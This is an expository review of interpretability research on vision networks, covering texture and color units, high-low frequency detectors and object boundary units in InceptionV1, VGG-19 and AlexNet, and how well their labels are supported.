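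Olah and colleagues found the necessary parts in the first two layers. Gabor filters in conv2d0 almost always come in pairs with opposite signs. In conv2d1, units they call complex Gabors add up several Gabor filters of similar orientation, including both members of such pairs.

The max pooling before conv2d1 also helps. Its window spans three first-layer outputs, spaced two pixels apart. If vertical stripes repeat every eight pixels, these outputs are a quarter of a period apart. Adding the pooled outputs of a filter and its negative then gives a total between one and two times the filter's peak response. Without pooling, the total would sometimes be zero.

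More complicated textures need another step. As a simplified example, let h and v be the responses of two complex Gabor units, one for horizontal stripes and one for vertical, each equal to 1 if its stripes are present and 0 if not. A later unit that computes

max(0, h + v − 1)

responds to a hatch pattern but to neither set of stripes alone. Since h and v hardly depend on position, the hatch response doesn't either. The later unit must also treat all positions alike. A 3 × 3 filter in conv2d2 covers nine positions of the previous layer, and equal weights at all nine preserve the indifference to position. Positive weights along one row and negative weights on either side would turn the same inputs into a line detector.

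### Texture detectors and shape detectors in VGG-19

Cadena and colleagues looked for this kind of invariance in VGG-19, a classifier with many layers of 3 × 3 filters, trained on the same ImageNet photographs. Much of their evidence comes from conv3_1, a layer of 256 units with receptive fields 24 pixels wide, slightly wider than those of conv2d2. They had reason to expect invariance there because they had earlier found that layers around conv3_1 best predict the activity of neurons in the primary visual cortex, including many complex cells.

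A single synthetic image can't show that a unit is invariant. A realistic complex cell may respond at more than 80 percent of its maximum at every phase, but it still responds slightly more to one phase than to the rest, and the optimization tends to find that phase. When Cadena and colleagues generated six images for a model cell of this kind, four were the same best image, which looks just like the image for a simple cell.

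They therefore generated six images together and rewarded them for being different. Starting from noise, the procedure maximizes

total response + α · (log-likelihood of the images) + λ · (distance between the two most similar images)

The middle term favors images that score as natural under a separate model. The last term increases the distance between images, measured in the activity of the network's preceding layer. It uses the distance between the two most similar images rather than the average distance. For an ideal complex cell, the average is highest when three images share one phase and the other three share the opposite phase, so maximizing it would show only two of the possible phases. Maximizing the smallest distance spreads the six images evenly, 60° apart in phase.

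A larger λ gives more variety but eventually weakens the response. For each unit, Cadena and colleagues kept the largest λ that left the average response above 90 percent of the maximum. They chose this cutoff by looking at the images, so it is subjective, though the curves do show the response dropping beyond some value of λ.

In conv3_1, the distance between the two most similar images at least doubled at this setting, and it grew up to a hundredfold for some units. Units in a copy of the network with random weights showed much less variety. That copy has the same convolutions and pooling, so the invariance comes mostly from training.

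One unit responded to a dark grid on a lighter background. The grid could shift or rotate and the background could be any color, but the spacing of the lines and the color of the grid had to stay the same. Cadena and colleagues call units like this texture detectors. Another unit, of a kind they call shape detectors, required a circular contour in the lower half of its receptive field. It tolerated changes in color and small changes in size, but not changes in position.

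To place all the units between these two examples, Cadena and colleagues devised two measures. The first, the shift-invariance index, uses a synthesized picture twice as wide as the receptive field, optimized so that every crop excites the unit. The index is the average response to these crops divided by the average response to the six images from before. A texture detector scores high because a large sheet of its texture excites it wherever the crop is taken, while a shape detector scores low because most crops put the required contour in the wrong place.

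The second measure compares the response to the six original images with the response to blends of them, made by averaging the pixels of each of the 15 possible pairs. Blending two grids at different angles destroys the grid pattern, so the texture detector's response drops. Blending two versions of a contour in the same place usually leaves a contour there, so the shape detector continues to respond.

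Across many layers, and most clearly in the conv3 group, units that scored high on one measure tended to score low on the other. A unit can score high on both. A complex cell would, since two sets of parallel stripes with different phases usually blend into stripes again. The negative relationship is therefore decent evidence that the distinction between texture and shape detectors is real within the network. But most units lie along a continuum, so any count of "texture units" depends on the chosen threshold. Within the conv3 group, the later layers also tended to be less shift-invariant than the earlier ones, whereas simply summing over larger and larger regions would have produced the opposite trend.

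The result did not carry over well to ResNet-50, a classifier whose skip connections add a layer's input to its output. Cadena and colleagues examined layers with receptive fields of similar size and found almost no units whose preferred images resembled crops of a texture, though many units tolerated small deformations. Both networks were trained on ImageNet and classify its images about equally well, so strongly shift-invariant texture units can't be necessary for good classification. ResNet-50 could still represent texture in combinations of units, which these measures would not detect.

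### Counting texture and color units by depth

Cadena and colleagues sorted units by how they respond to changes, without having to name the patterns. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) names them automatically, using a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts. These include 47 textures (such as "striped" and "chequered") and 11 colors, along with objects, parts, materials and scenes.

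For each unit, the method finds the response level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions in the whole collection. It marks the positions above that level, enlarges the result to the size of the image, and compares it with the area people labeled for a concept. The score is

IoU = (area in both) / (area in either)

where IoU stands for intersection over union. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, the concept covers 4,000, and 400 lie in both, the score is 400 / 4,600, or about 0.087. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04, and they report only the best label. This is a low bar for calling something a detector, although they found that changing the threshold did not change how networks ranked against each other.

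The 0.04 threshold is too high for common colors. A unit marks only about 0.5 percent of all positions, so its score for a color that fills a share p of all pixels can't be much above 0.005 / p. If the color fills more than an eighth of all pixels, this limit is below 0.04, even for a unit that responds only to that color.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) counts units by type in AlexNet, an older classifier with five convolutional layers. The table includes only units for which human raters accepted a description written by other people. The last two columns give the share of votes that accepted the human-written and the automatic labels for texture units.

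| Layer | All units | Describable units | Color | Texture | Object | Human texture labels | Automatic texture labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 68% | 26% |
| conv2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 81% | 58% |
| conv3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 83% | 42% |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 81% | 54% |
| conv5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 96% | 39% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that color and texture dominate the first two layers, which is true among describable units. Color units fall steadily from 38 percent of all units in conv1 to 5 percent in conv5, while texture units stay between 17 and 21 percent through conv4 and then drop to 9 percent in conv5. Texture units are most numerous in conv4, and they stop dominating because object units appear alongside them.

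Raters accepted at most 58 percent of the automatic texture labels in any layer, and only about a quarter in conv1. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor results in conv1 to the vocabulary, because its colors and textures describe only a minority of that layer's units well.

The published labels for a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet show the problem. MIT CSAIL lists 13 of the 96 units in conv1 as detectors, with six labeled as textures, six as colors, and one as "sky". Five of the six texture labels are "veined". A first-layer filter 11 pixels wide is too simple to distinguish veins from other thin lines, so these units probably respond to some kind of edge or fine stripe that is common on veined surfaces. Most of the other 83 units also match a texture better than anything else, but too weakly to count as detectors. The best white and black units score only 0.03 and 0.02, perhaps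 because those colors are so common.

Olah and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared their families with labels from this kind of method. In mixed3b, many units that looked like detectors of curves, boundaries or eyes in photographs weakly matched something else, often an object that seems implausible for such an early layer. The best match for unit 372 was "cat", but the unit appears to respond to whiskers pointing left. Cats and whiskers appear together, and the vocabulary has no label for "pointing left" because it merges labels that differ only in position. It also has no suitable label for the boundary units in the same layer.

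Bau and colleagues gave one good reason to study individual units. They replaced the 256 units of conv5, in AlexNet trained on scenes, with 256 random mixtures of those units. The mixtures contain the same information, but they matched 80 percent fewer distinct concepts. Zhou and colleagues then retrained the later layers on mixed and unmixed versions, and accuracy was nearly the same (51.7 and 51.9 percent). The original units therefore match more concepts than random directions in the layer do, even though the network can classify scenes about equally well from either. The experiment used the last convolutional layer, though, and texture units in the early layers might behave differently.

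Texture units can form without object labels. Bau and colleagues also examined versions of AlexNet trained on tasks that needed no human labels, such as solving image jigsaw puzzles or adding color to gray photographs. In conv5, these networks had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. The coloring network had almost no color detectors, which makes sense because its input had no color. Training on scenes without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, also produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

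### Texture as correlations between units

A network can represent texture even if none of its units is a texture detector. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge showed this in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), again with VGG-19. They described a texture by how strongly the units of a layer respond together. For units i and j, with responses Fᵢ(p) and Fⱼ(p) at position p, the measure is

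Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢ(p) Fⱼ(p)

The Gram matrix is the table of these sums for all pairs of units. Because each sum covers every position, the matrix records which units respond together but not where.

For example, suppose one unit responds to horizontal stripes and another to vertical stripes, and both are measured at the same four positions. In a picture with patches of cross-hatching, both might respond with (1, 0, 1, 0), so the products of their responses at each position add up to 2. In a picture where horizontal and vertical patches alternate, the responses might be (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), which gives a sum of 0. Each unit has the same average response in both pictures, so only the sum of products distinguishes them. Reordering the four positions in the same way for both units changes neither the averages nor the sum.

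To make a new texture, Gatys and colleagues computed Gram matrices for a photograph at several layers, then adjusted the pixels of a noise image until its matrices were nearly the same. The results often look like another piece of the same material, with the stones or leaves in different places. Matching only the first layer produces little more than structured noise, and adding later layers reproduces larger elements. If the original is a photograph of a scene, the new picture keeps many local details but scrambles their arrangement.

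This is strong evidence that correlations within the early and middle layers, with position discarded, capture most of what people see as texture, but much weaker evidence for texture units. The Gram matrix averages over positions, so the method would work even if every unit were a simple cell that responds at only one phase. A texture unit in InceptionV1 has to average inside its own receptive field, as the complex Gabors do.

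People who synthesize textures and transfer artistic styles find that VGG features work substantially better than those of residual networks such as ResNet-50. Cadena and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50's shortage of shift-invariant units could explain this. That's plausible, but they did not test it, and the two architectures differ in many other ways.

### Texture beyond single units

These studies date from 2015 to 2020, and most examine what a single unit responds to. Gorton later trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1, which replace the units with a larger set of components: twice as many in conv2d0, four times as many in conv2d1 and conv2d2, and eight times as many in mixed3a and mixed3b. With eight times as many components, a unit that responds to both fur and an unrelated pattern could split into two more selective texture components. The earlier family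 counts would then describe how the network represents textures across its units, and the network could distinguish more textures than those counts include.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, applied the method to the later layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. He reports that similar features gather in the same branch of an Inception module, with examples from the 5×5 branch and one 1×1 branch. These layers come after mixed3a and mixed3b, so the result neither confirms nor revises the texture families found there.

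Neuroscience News' *AI Models Predict New Vision Mechanisms in Real Brains* reports on recent work in which researchers trained networks to reproduce the responses of individual neurons in mice, used the networks to predict which images would excite each neuron, and then tested the predictions in real brains. Some neurons had a receptive field in two parts, one tuned to a texture and the other to a specific arrangement, and the two parts preferred different levels of detail. Such a neuron would detect texture in one part of its receptive field and shape in the other, and the researchers think it helps to separate objects from their backgrounds.

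## How boundary units are wired in InceptionV1

Finding where a fine texture ends requires comparing two places, because a unit that responds to the texture anywhere in its receptive field can't locate the border. In InceptionV1, the high-low frequency detectors of mixed3a make this comparison, and the boundary units of mixed3b combine their output with other evidence, such as brightness edges and changes of color. Researchers can trace much of this calculation by reading the weights. Olah and colleagues call the units and the weighted connections between them a circuit.

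### Comparing fine and coarse texture

A detector for a change from fine texture on the left to coarse texture on the right could get its orientation in two ways. Units in conv2d2, the previous layer, might already respond to such a change over a small area, so the detector only has to add their responses along a vertical line. Or conv2d2 might measure only how much fine or coarse texture there is at each position, so the detector has to compare the left and right sides itself.

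The weights show that the detector compares the textures on the two sides of its field. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues describe the inputs to unit 110 of mixed3a, most of which fall into two groups, units that respond to fine textures and units that respond to coarse ones. One group excites unit 110 from the left side of its field and inhibits it from the right, and the other does the opposite. The same two groups supply the other high-low frequency detectors, with the pattern of excitation and inhibition rotated to a different angle.

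To check that the groups were real, Schubert and colleagues approximated the weights with a small number of components. For a single detector, the weight from unit i at position p becomes

w(p, i) ≈ s₁(p) · c₁(i) + s₂(p) · c₂(i)

Here c₁ and c₂ list how much each conv2d2 unit contributes to each component. All the detectors share these lists, whose entries can't be negative. The maps s₁ and s₂ are specific to each detector and can have both positive and negative values. This one-sided form of non-negative matrix factorization produced one component for fine texture (the high-frequency factor) and one for coarse texture (the low-frequency factor). Each factor combines several units. The five largest weights range from 0.93 to 0.55 in the high-frequency factor and from 0.44 to 0.34 in the low-frequency factor.

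They then tested the two factors on artificial images, each with a single frequency throughout. The high-frequency factor responded to fine patterns and the low-frequency factor to coarse ones, and rotating the patterns had little effect on either. So neither factor responds only to one particular fine or coarse pattern, such as narrow vertical stripes.

The architecture may have made the factors look cleaner than they otherwise would. Between conv2d2 and these detectors, a 1×1 convolution reduces the number of channels, and a 3×3 convolution then combines the reduced channels across positions. Researchers study the product of the two convolutions' weights, and this product already resembles the factorization. But similar factors also appear in networks without this bottleneck, so the bottleneck can't fully explain them.

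The two maps for each detector are close to mirror images, with the low-frequency factor exciting the detector wherever the high-frequency factor inhibits it. Each column of weights also has a rough 1-2-1 pattern. Schubert and colleagues point out that this resembles the Sobel filter, a classical edge detector that subtracts the brightness on one side of a pixel from the brightness on the other and gives the middle row double weight. A high-low frequency detector performs a very similar operation on maps of fine and coarse texture instead of brightness.

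In an idealized version, all weights are +1 or −1 and there are no biases. Let H be the response to fine detail and L the response to coarse detail, each measured on the left and the right. Before rectification, the total of a detector for fine texture on the left is

D = (H_left − H_right) + (L_right − L_left)

If the fine-detail responses are 0.9 on the left and 0.2 on the right, and the coarse responses are 0.1 on the left and 0.7 on the right, then D is 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3.

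Because the fine and coarse terms have opposite signs, the detector is generally less sensitive to overall contrast and more sensitive to the balance between the two. Suppose the same gravel covers both sides, but the right half is in shade, where contrast is lower. If both factors respond with 0.6 in the sun and 0.3 in the shade, a detector that compared only fine detail would have a total of 0.3. The coarse term contributes −0.3, so D is zero. The cancellation is exact only because the fine and coarse responses are equal in this example.

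*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) uses this circuit as its simplest example of rotational equivariance, which means that rotating the image has the same effect as switching to another unit in the same family. The two inputs have almost no preferred angle. A detector's preferred angle comes entirely from how it arranges these inputs, so rotating the weights rotates the detector.

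One exception is unit 181 of conv2d2, which already responds to a contrast between two textures. Its weights to unit 70 of mixed3a still follow the pattern of the high-frequency factor, perhaps with a slight positive bias everywhere. If unit 181 were supplying a border it had already detected, the weights would form a positive stripe down the middle of the field. Schubert and colleagues suggest that unit 181 responds more strongly to fine patterns. The high-frequency factor also responds weakly to bright green and magenta, which may be why synthetic images for the detectors show those colors on the fine side. The label "frequency" therefore describes most, but not all, of what the detectors compute.

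### A vertical boundary in unit 345

Unit 345 of mixed3b responds to vertical boundaries. It receives strong excitation from high-low frequency detectors for a vertical border, brightness edge detectors, color contrast detectors, and end-of-line units, which respond where a line stops.

The first three correspond to familiar differences between surfaces. Line ends are a less obvious cue, but an object usually cuts off the pattern behind it. If a person stands in front of a brick wall, the mortar lines stop at the person's outline. A single line end could belong to a scratch, but several stacked vertically are good evidence that something is in front of the wall. This is probably why line ends help, although the weights show only that the unit uses them.

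The positive weights from the frequency detectors form a vertical line in the unit's field. Unit 345 applies a 5×5 filter to mixed3a, whose positions lie 8 pixels apart, so the first and last rows of the filter are 32 pixels apart in the image. A simplified formula for the unit is

response = max(0, b + Σ (f · F(y) + e · E(y) + c · C(y) + t · T(y)))

The sum runs over the rows y along the line. F, E, C and T are the evidence from frequency changes, edges, color contrasts and line ends, and f, e, c and t are their weights. The real unit has a separate weight for every input unit at every position.

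Because the unit adds evidence along a line, it responds more strongly to long boundaries than to isolated marks. If a frequency change contributes 1.3 at each of five rows and the bias is −2, a full-height boundary gives 6.5 − 2 = 4.5. A single patch of changed texture gives 1.3 − 2 = −0.7, which rectification sets to zero. The unit is also sensitive to position, because a boundary well to one side of the line misses the positive weights. A texture unit instead has similar weights across its field.

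A boundary unit adds different cues at the same place, so one cue can make up for the absence of another. At the border between fine and coarse gravel of equal brightness, E and C may be close to zero while F is large. A red ball in front of a smooth green wall would produce a large C and perhaps a large E, even if F is small. A shadow on a pavement produces a large E, but the texture is the same on both sides, so the unit should respond more weakly than at a border where several cues coincide. This is a prediction from the wiring, and the size of the difference depends on the actual weights and bias.

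The four cues for this unit are also hard to rank. Schubert and colleagues report that lower-level edge detectors contribute some of the strongest weights to object boundary units, and that supporting boundary units seems to be the most important role of the frequency detectors. These statements are compatible because the first is about the inputs to boundary units and the second is about the outputs of frequency detectors. Neither shows which cue contributes most on typical photographs, which also depends on how active each input is.

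### Why polarity drops out

Unit 345 responds about equally to fine texture on the left of a vertical border and fine texture on the right. A single high-low frequency detector can't do this, but two with opposite signs can, in the same way as a pair of opposite edge units. Their totals are D and −D, and adding the rectified outputs gives

max(D, 0) + max(−D, 0) = |D|

The table applies this to the earlier example, its mirror image and a uniform patch, with the same idealization of equal weights and no biases.

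| Image | Fine detail (left, right) | Coarse detail (left, right) | D | Fine-left detector | Fine-right detector | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine left, coarse right | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Mirror image | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.1 | −1.3 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Uniform fine texture | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is the same for the first two images, although their left and right sides are swapped. It is zero for the uniform patch, even though that patch has a lot of fine detail. The boundary unit's input therefore measures how much the two sides differ, much as a half-disc gradient does.

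The sum can still be the same for both polarities when the detectors have biases. If both have a bias of −0.3, they give max(D − 0.3, 0) and max(−D − 0.3, 0). Each of the first two images then produces a sum of 1.0, and any difference smaller than 0.3 in magnitude produces 0. Unequal weights leave some preference for one polarity. For example, with no biases and weights of 1 and 0.8 from the two detectors to the boundary unit, the two images contribute 1.3 and 1.04.

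The real detectors are not perfect opposites. There are fifteen, so they can't all form pairs. Each responds to a range of orientations, so several neighboring detectors can together cover the opposite polarity. Schubert and colleagues therefore claim only that later units respond "roughly the same way" to both polarities. Their evidence is that unit 345 has strong positive weights from detectors of both kinds, and that the weights from detectors of opposite polarity look very similar.

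Brightness and color go through the same process at other points in the network. The complex Gabor units in conv2d1 sum edge filters of opposite sign, so much of the information about which side is brighter is lost before the signal reaches mixed3b. For color, Olah and colleagues describe how color-contrast units connect to line units. In a picture with green on the left and purple on the right, moving every hue halfway around the color wheel swaps the two colors, and so does turning the picture by 180 degrees. Vertical color contrasts of every hue excite a vertical line unit, and these include both orders of each pair of colors, so the unit responds to a change of color regardless of which color is on which side. Horizontal color contrasts inhibit the same unit, so a change of color excites it only if the change runs across the line.

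Boundary units are also difficult to study because polarity drops out. Researchers usually estimate how a unit depends on another unit two layers back using expanded weights, the product of the two steps without the rectification between them. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) gives unit 345 as an example of where this fails.

In the idealized version, a conv2d2 unit for fine texture on the left has a weight of +1 to the fine-left detector and −1 to the fine-right detector. Both detectors excite unit 345. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products gives an expanded weight of 1 − 1 = 0, even though fine texture on the left does affect unit 345. Because of rectification, only one of the detectors is active at a time. In the first image of the table, a little more fine detail on the left increases the response, and in the mirror image it reduces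 the response by the same amount, so the two effects average to zero. *Visualizing Weights* shows this with unit 89 of conv2d2, which strongly influences the frequency detectors feeding unit 345 but has almost no influence on unit 345 in the expanded weights.

The factorization that worked well for the frequency detectors has a related problem when applied in its basic form to a boundary unit. It puts detectors of both polarities into one component, because the unit uses them in the same way. The component then seems to respond to fine texture on the left and on the right at once, which makes it hard to interpret. *Visualizing Weights* suggests several remedies, such as calculating the greatest effect one unit can have on another in any image, or the effect in one particular image. All of them require some assumption about the image, because the sign of the effect depends on the image.

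### Other boundary units and the use of inhibition

Schubert and colleagues describe three more object boundary units in mixed3b: 376, 368 and 151. All three receive input from high-low frequency detectors. For each unit, the weights from detectors with the same orientation but opposite polarity are very similar. The units differ in where the positive and negative weights lie and which orientations they apply to. This layout contributes to the overall shape of the boundary each unit detects.

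A unit can ignore the polarity of a frequency change and still treat its two sides differently. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, describes unit 376 as responding to boundaries with a preference for fur on one side, and her sparse autoencoder separates a general boundary component from a fur-specific one. The unit could get this preference from fur units that provide input on one side only, while the frequency detectors still contribute |D|. A black cat and a white cat on the same sofa might then excite the unit equally, but the same outline with the fur on the other side might excite it less.

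The weights of unit 314, which Schubert and colleagues call a double boundary unit, show another way to use frequency detectors. Some frequency detectors excite the unit when they respond to a boundary at a particular place and angle. Others strongly inhibit it when they respond to a change of texture where its preferred pattern has none. This inhibition lowers the unit's response when a boundary crosses a surface that should continue.

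A simplified example is a unit that detects a vertical strip of material, such as a belt or a plank, with a border on each side. Each border contributes 1.3, and the unit subtracts any frequency change that cuts across the strip. An unbroken strip gives 2.6. If the material changes halfway down with a difference of 1.3, the total falls to 1.3. If both detectors for that orientation inhibit the unit, the subtracted amount is again |D|, so the polarity of the change doesn't matter.

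A lack of inhibition is fairly weak evidence that a surface continues. The frequency detectors are inactive both in the middle of an unbroken plank and where a red plank meets a green one with the same grain. To detect that break, the unit would need inhibition from color contrasts as well. It also needs a source of excitation, since a lack of inhibition can't raise its total input above zero.

Inhibition makes the unit more specific. With excitation alone, it would respond to any picture with enough texture borders in the right places, including a patchwork with extra borders between them. The negative weights let it respond strongly to the strip but weakly to the patchwork. According to Schubert and colleagues, the frequency detectors help detect more complex object shapes in mixed4a and later layers in the same two ways, by supplying evidence of boundaries and of unbroken surfaces.

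### Are boundary units the "goal" of frequency detectors?

The researchers who mapped the early layers of InceptionV1 have called boundary units the "goal" of the high-low frequency detectors, as shorthand for an argument about training. Training adjusts a weight only insofar as the change improves the network's final answers, so an early unit can develop a useful function only if later units use its output. High-low frequency detectors seem an odd thing for a classifier to learn, and their use by boundary units is a plausible explanation for why they develop.

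The main evidence is Schubert and colleagues' ranking of the units in mixed3b by the L2 norm of their weights from all the high-low frequency detectors. Eight of the top 20 units take part in boundary detection. Most of the examples the researchers give are object boundary units, and the rest are double boundary units and miscellaneous ones.

Eight of 20 is a strong connection, though it is less than half. Boundary detection can still be the largest single use of the frequency detectors if the remaining twelve units are spread over many families. Other units that use these detectors respond to bumps and notches in an outline, to lines and to curves. Unit 365 responds to an hourglass shape, and unit 276 responds to one texture in the center of its field and another around it. Judging how unusual eight is also requires knowing what share of all 480 units in the layer take part in boundary detection.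 If the share were 5 percent, a random 20 would include one such unit on average, and if it were 30 percent, six.

The ranking also treats excitation and inhibition alike because squaring removes the sign, which is reasonable here since unit 314 uses both. But it doesn't account for how often the frequency detectors are active, and a unit with many small weights from other sources might depend on the frequency detectors less than its rank suggests. *Visualizing Weights* warns that networks have a long tail of small weights, which researchers usually ignore because there are too many to examine, and that nobody knows how much of a unit's behavior depends on them.

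The weights show whether a connection exists, its sign and where in the field it applies, but not the order in which units formed during training. The frequency detectors might have formed first because they helped texture or shape units, and boundary units might have used them later. The final weights could look the same whether or not this happened. Olah's 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* lists how circuits develop during training as an open problem.

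More direct tests would have to change the network. One could block the connections from frequency detectors to boundary units throughout training and see whether the frequency detectors still form. If they did, boundary units could not be the only reason they form. Removing the same connections after training would instead show how much the network's boundary responses and final classifications depend on them.

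Olah gives an example of editing a trained network, though the circuit is much later in the network. Removing a unit for right-facing animal heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right. In the hand-built curve circuit, a small program set the weights of hundreds of units across five layers without copying the original weights. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues found in *Curve Circuits* (2021) that the hand-built curve units respond to drawn curves much like the natural ones do, across a range of radii and orientations.

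A successful reconstruction is better evidence of how a unit works than a plausible reading of its weights, because a missing step would make the reconstruction fail. Boundary units would be harder to reconstruct than curve detectors. The hand-built curve detectors handle changes of color and texture less well than the originals, which is tolerable for units that respond to the shape of a line. Boundary units get much of their evidence from these changes, so a reconstruction would have to include the parts that the hand-built curve detectors leave out.

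### Boundary and curve units in the 5×5 branch

Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) found in *Branch Specialization* that the 5×5 branch of mixed3b contains a disproportionate number of the layer's boundary units, along with many units for eyes and fur. The branch also contains all 30 of the layer's curve-related units, which include single and double curves, circles, spirals and S-shapes. It has 96 of the layer's 480 units, so random placement would put about six of the curve-related units there, and the probability of all 30 landing there is less than 1 in 10²⁰.

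This number rules out random placement but is not a good measure of how strong the specialization is, because the researchers chose the curve category after looking at the units, and units in a family are hardly independent of one another. The result is less striking for boundary units than for curves. If units are numbered in the order the module stacks its branches, units 320 to 415 are in the 5×5 branch. Boundary units 345, 368 and 376 fall in that range, but 151 and 314 belong to the 3×3 branch.

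*Branch Specialization* suggests a feedback loop during training as the likely cause. The 5×5 filters can use only the few channels that their branch's reduce stage passes on. If these channels happen to contain information about pieces of curves early in training, the filters can form curve units more easily than, say, color units. As curve units form, training improves the curve information in the reduced channels, which makes curve units even easier to form. Many boundary, eye and fur units share components with curve units, so they would benefit from the same channels. This explanation is an untested intuition, but it fits the observed grouping.

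Units for long contours might instead form in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b because of filter size, since that branch covers up to 91 pixels of the image and the 3×3 branch only up to 75. *Branch Specialization* counters that the previous module, mixed3a, has similar features at the same scale but divides them differently between branches. All nine of the mixed3a units that compare black and white with color are in its 5×5 branch, which has only 32 of the layer's 256 units. That branch has no curve units, and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b has no color units.

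Large filters therefore don't lead to one particular kind of unit. They might still help boundary and curve units form in mixed3b, since something has to start the feedback loop and the extra space in a larger filter could be enough. AlexNet is a clearer example of branch specialization because the two branches in its first layer have filters of the same size. One branch develops black-and-white Gabor filters and the other develops color units, and the same split appears when researchers retrain the network. So branches can specialize without a difference in filter size, but this doesn't explain why boundary units gather where they do.

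The specialization also looks weaker in combinations of units than in single units. Gorton first trained her sparse autoencoder on the 5×5 branch of mixed3b alone, assuming that a feature would stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best. She later trained one on the whole layer, and even the most specialized component had only about 80 percent of its positive weight on 5×5 units. Some components had almost none there, and many were spread across branches. Curve components were again among the most concentrated, but she does not report the same for boundary components. A boundary unit in the 5×5 branch may therefore be only part of how the layer represents that boundary.

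Bozoukov found similar partial concentration in later layers. In mixed4d, for example, components for animal parts generally have about 40 to 60 percent of their weight on the 5×5 branch, while color components tend to rely heavily on the 1×1 branch. In mixed3a, the units that compare black and white with color are in the 5×5 branch. The branch that handles color therefore varies by layer, which is further evidence against filter size as the main explanation.

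Curve and boundary units often share a branch, but a curve unit depends mainly on the path of a contour, while a boundary unit depends more on whether the contour's two sides differ in color, fineness of texture or some other way. Olah and colleagues show that curve units in mixed3b receive excitation from smaller curve units of the same orientation in mixed3a, placed along the path of the arc, and inhibition from those of the opposite orientation.

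Curve units and straight-boundary units respond differently when the image is rotated by 180 degrees. The rotation turns an arc that bends upward into one that bends downward, so a curve unit that responded to the first would stop responding. A straight vertical border stays vertical but its sides swap, and unit 345 is mostly unaffected by the swap. A full set of curve units therefore has to cover 360 degrees, while units for straight boundaries need to cover only 180.

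A thin arc drawn in ink on white paper is a good stimulus for a curve unit. It would give a boundary unit some evidence from edges but very little from color or texture, because the paper is the same on both sides. If two kinds of gravel meet along an arc without a drawn line, the change in texture would excite the frequency detectors along the whole border, so boundary units should be better suited to this image. The division between curve and boundary units isn't strict, because edges contribute to both and the frequency detectors also send some of their output to units for curve-like shapes.

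## How well the labels are supported, and other networks

The weights of unit 345 show that frequency changes, brightness edges, color contrasts and line ends can all excite it. They don't show how it responds to photographs, where it might behave mostly like an edge detector with a few minor extra inputs. Convincing evidence for the boundary label would show that the unit responds more to boundaries than to other edges, and still responds when a boundary has only one of these cues.

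### What the boundary label rests on

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that curve detectors really detect curves, and recommend using the same list to test other labels. The table applies the list to three families in InceptionV1.

| Argument | Curve detectors | High-low frequency detectors | Boundary units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images show the feature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strongly activating photographs show it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
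| Drawn stimuli produce the expected responses | Yes | Yes | None found |
| Rotating an image moves the response to the next unit | Yes | With drawn stimuli only | None found |
| The weights can compute the feature | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a few units |
| Later units use it as expected | Yes | Yes | Little published |
| A hand-built copy behaves similarly | Yes | None found | None found |

The first two rows are weak evidence for the boundary label, because an edge detector could produce much the same pictures. The researchers who sorted the units into families acknowledge that boundary units at first look like more edge or curve detectors in synthetic images and photographs. They chose the boundary label because the units' weights combine several cues. They also suspect that only some of their families are real, and describe many others as categories of convenience or groups in which they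 have low confidence.

The high-low frequency detectors have better support. Besides the tuning curves, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* presents a set of synthetic images optimized to excite unit 136 and to differ from one another. All of them contained a contrast between fine and coarse detail, so probably no other kind of pattern excites the unit as strongly. This method could still have missed a pattern that excites it to 70 percent of its maximum.

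Good evidence for the frequency detectors is not evidence for the boundary units. Schubert and colleagues state that frequency detectors are not boundary detectors, since they also respond where the level of detail changes within an object. A boundary unit that relies on them could wrongly respond there too, unless its other inputs prevent it.

### How much people learn from pictures of a unit

Most labels in the early layers rest mainly on pictures, so it matters how much people can learn from these pictures. In the main experiment by Borowski and colleagues, ten participants saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that strongly inhibited it. They were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic images and 92 percent with photographs. With photographs they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Without examples, they did little better than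 guessing.

A second experiment with 23 people varied the number of examples. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was about 65 percent for synthetic images and 73 percent for photographs. Published diagrams of InceptionV1 often represent a unit by one synthetic image, from which a reader evidently can't learn much about how the unit behaves.

Borowski and colleagues also checked whether researchers had made the method look better by publishing unusually clear examples. People did slightly better on hand-picked units than on random ones, but the difference was not significant. With ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Experts and lay people did about equally well.

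The task measures whether people can match pictures, which doesn't require the right label. Someone who sees nine images with a vertical contour in the middle can choose the new photograph with a vertical contour without knowing whether the unit responds to boundaries, brightness edges or long lines. So even 92 percent accuracy for a boundary unit would leave its label in doubt.

Three participants said the inhibiting images were important to their decisions. Such images are especially useful for units that compare two sides, because they can show which arrangement inhibits the unit.

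### Borders between sharp and blurred regions in AlexNet

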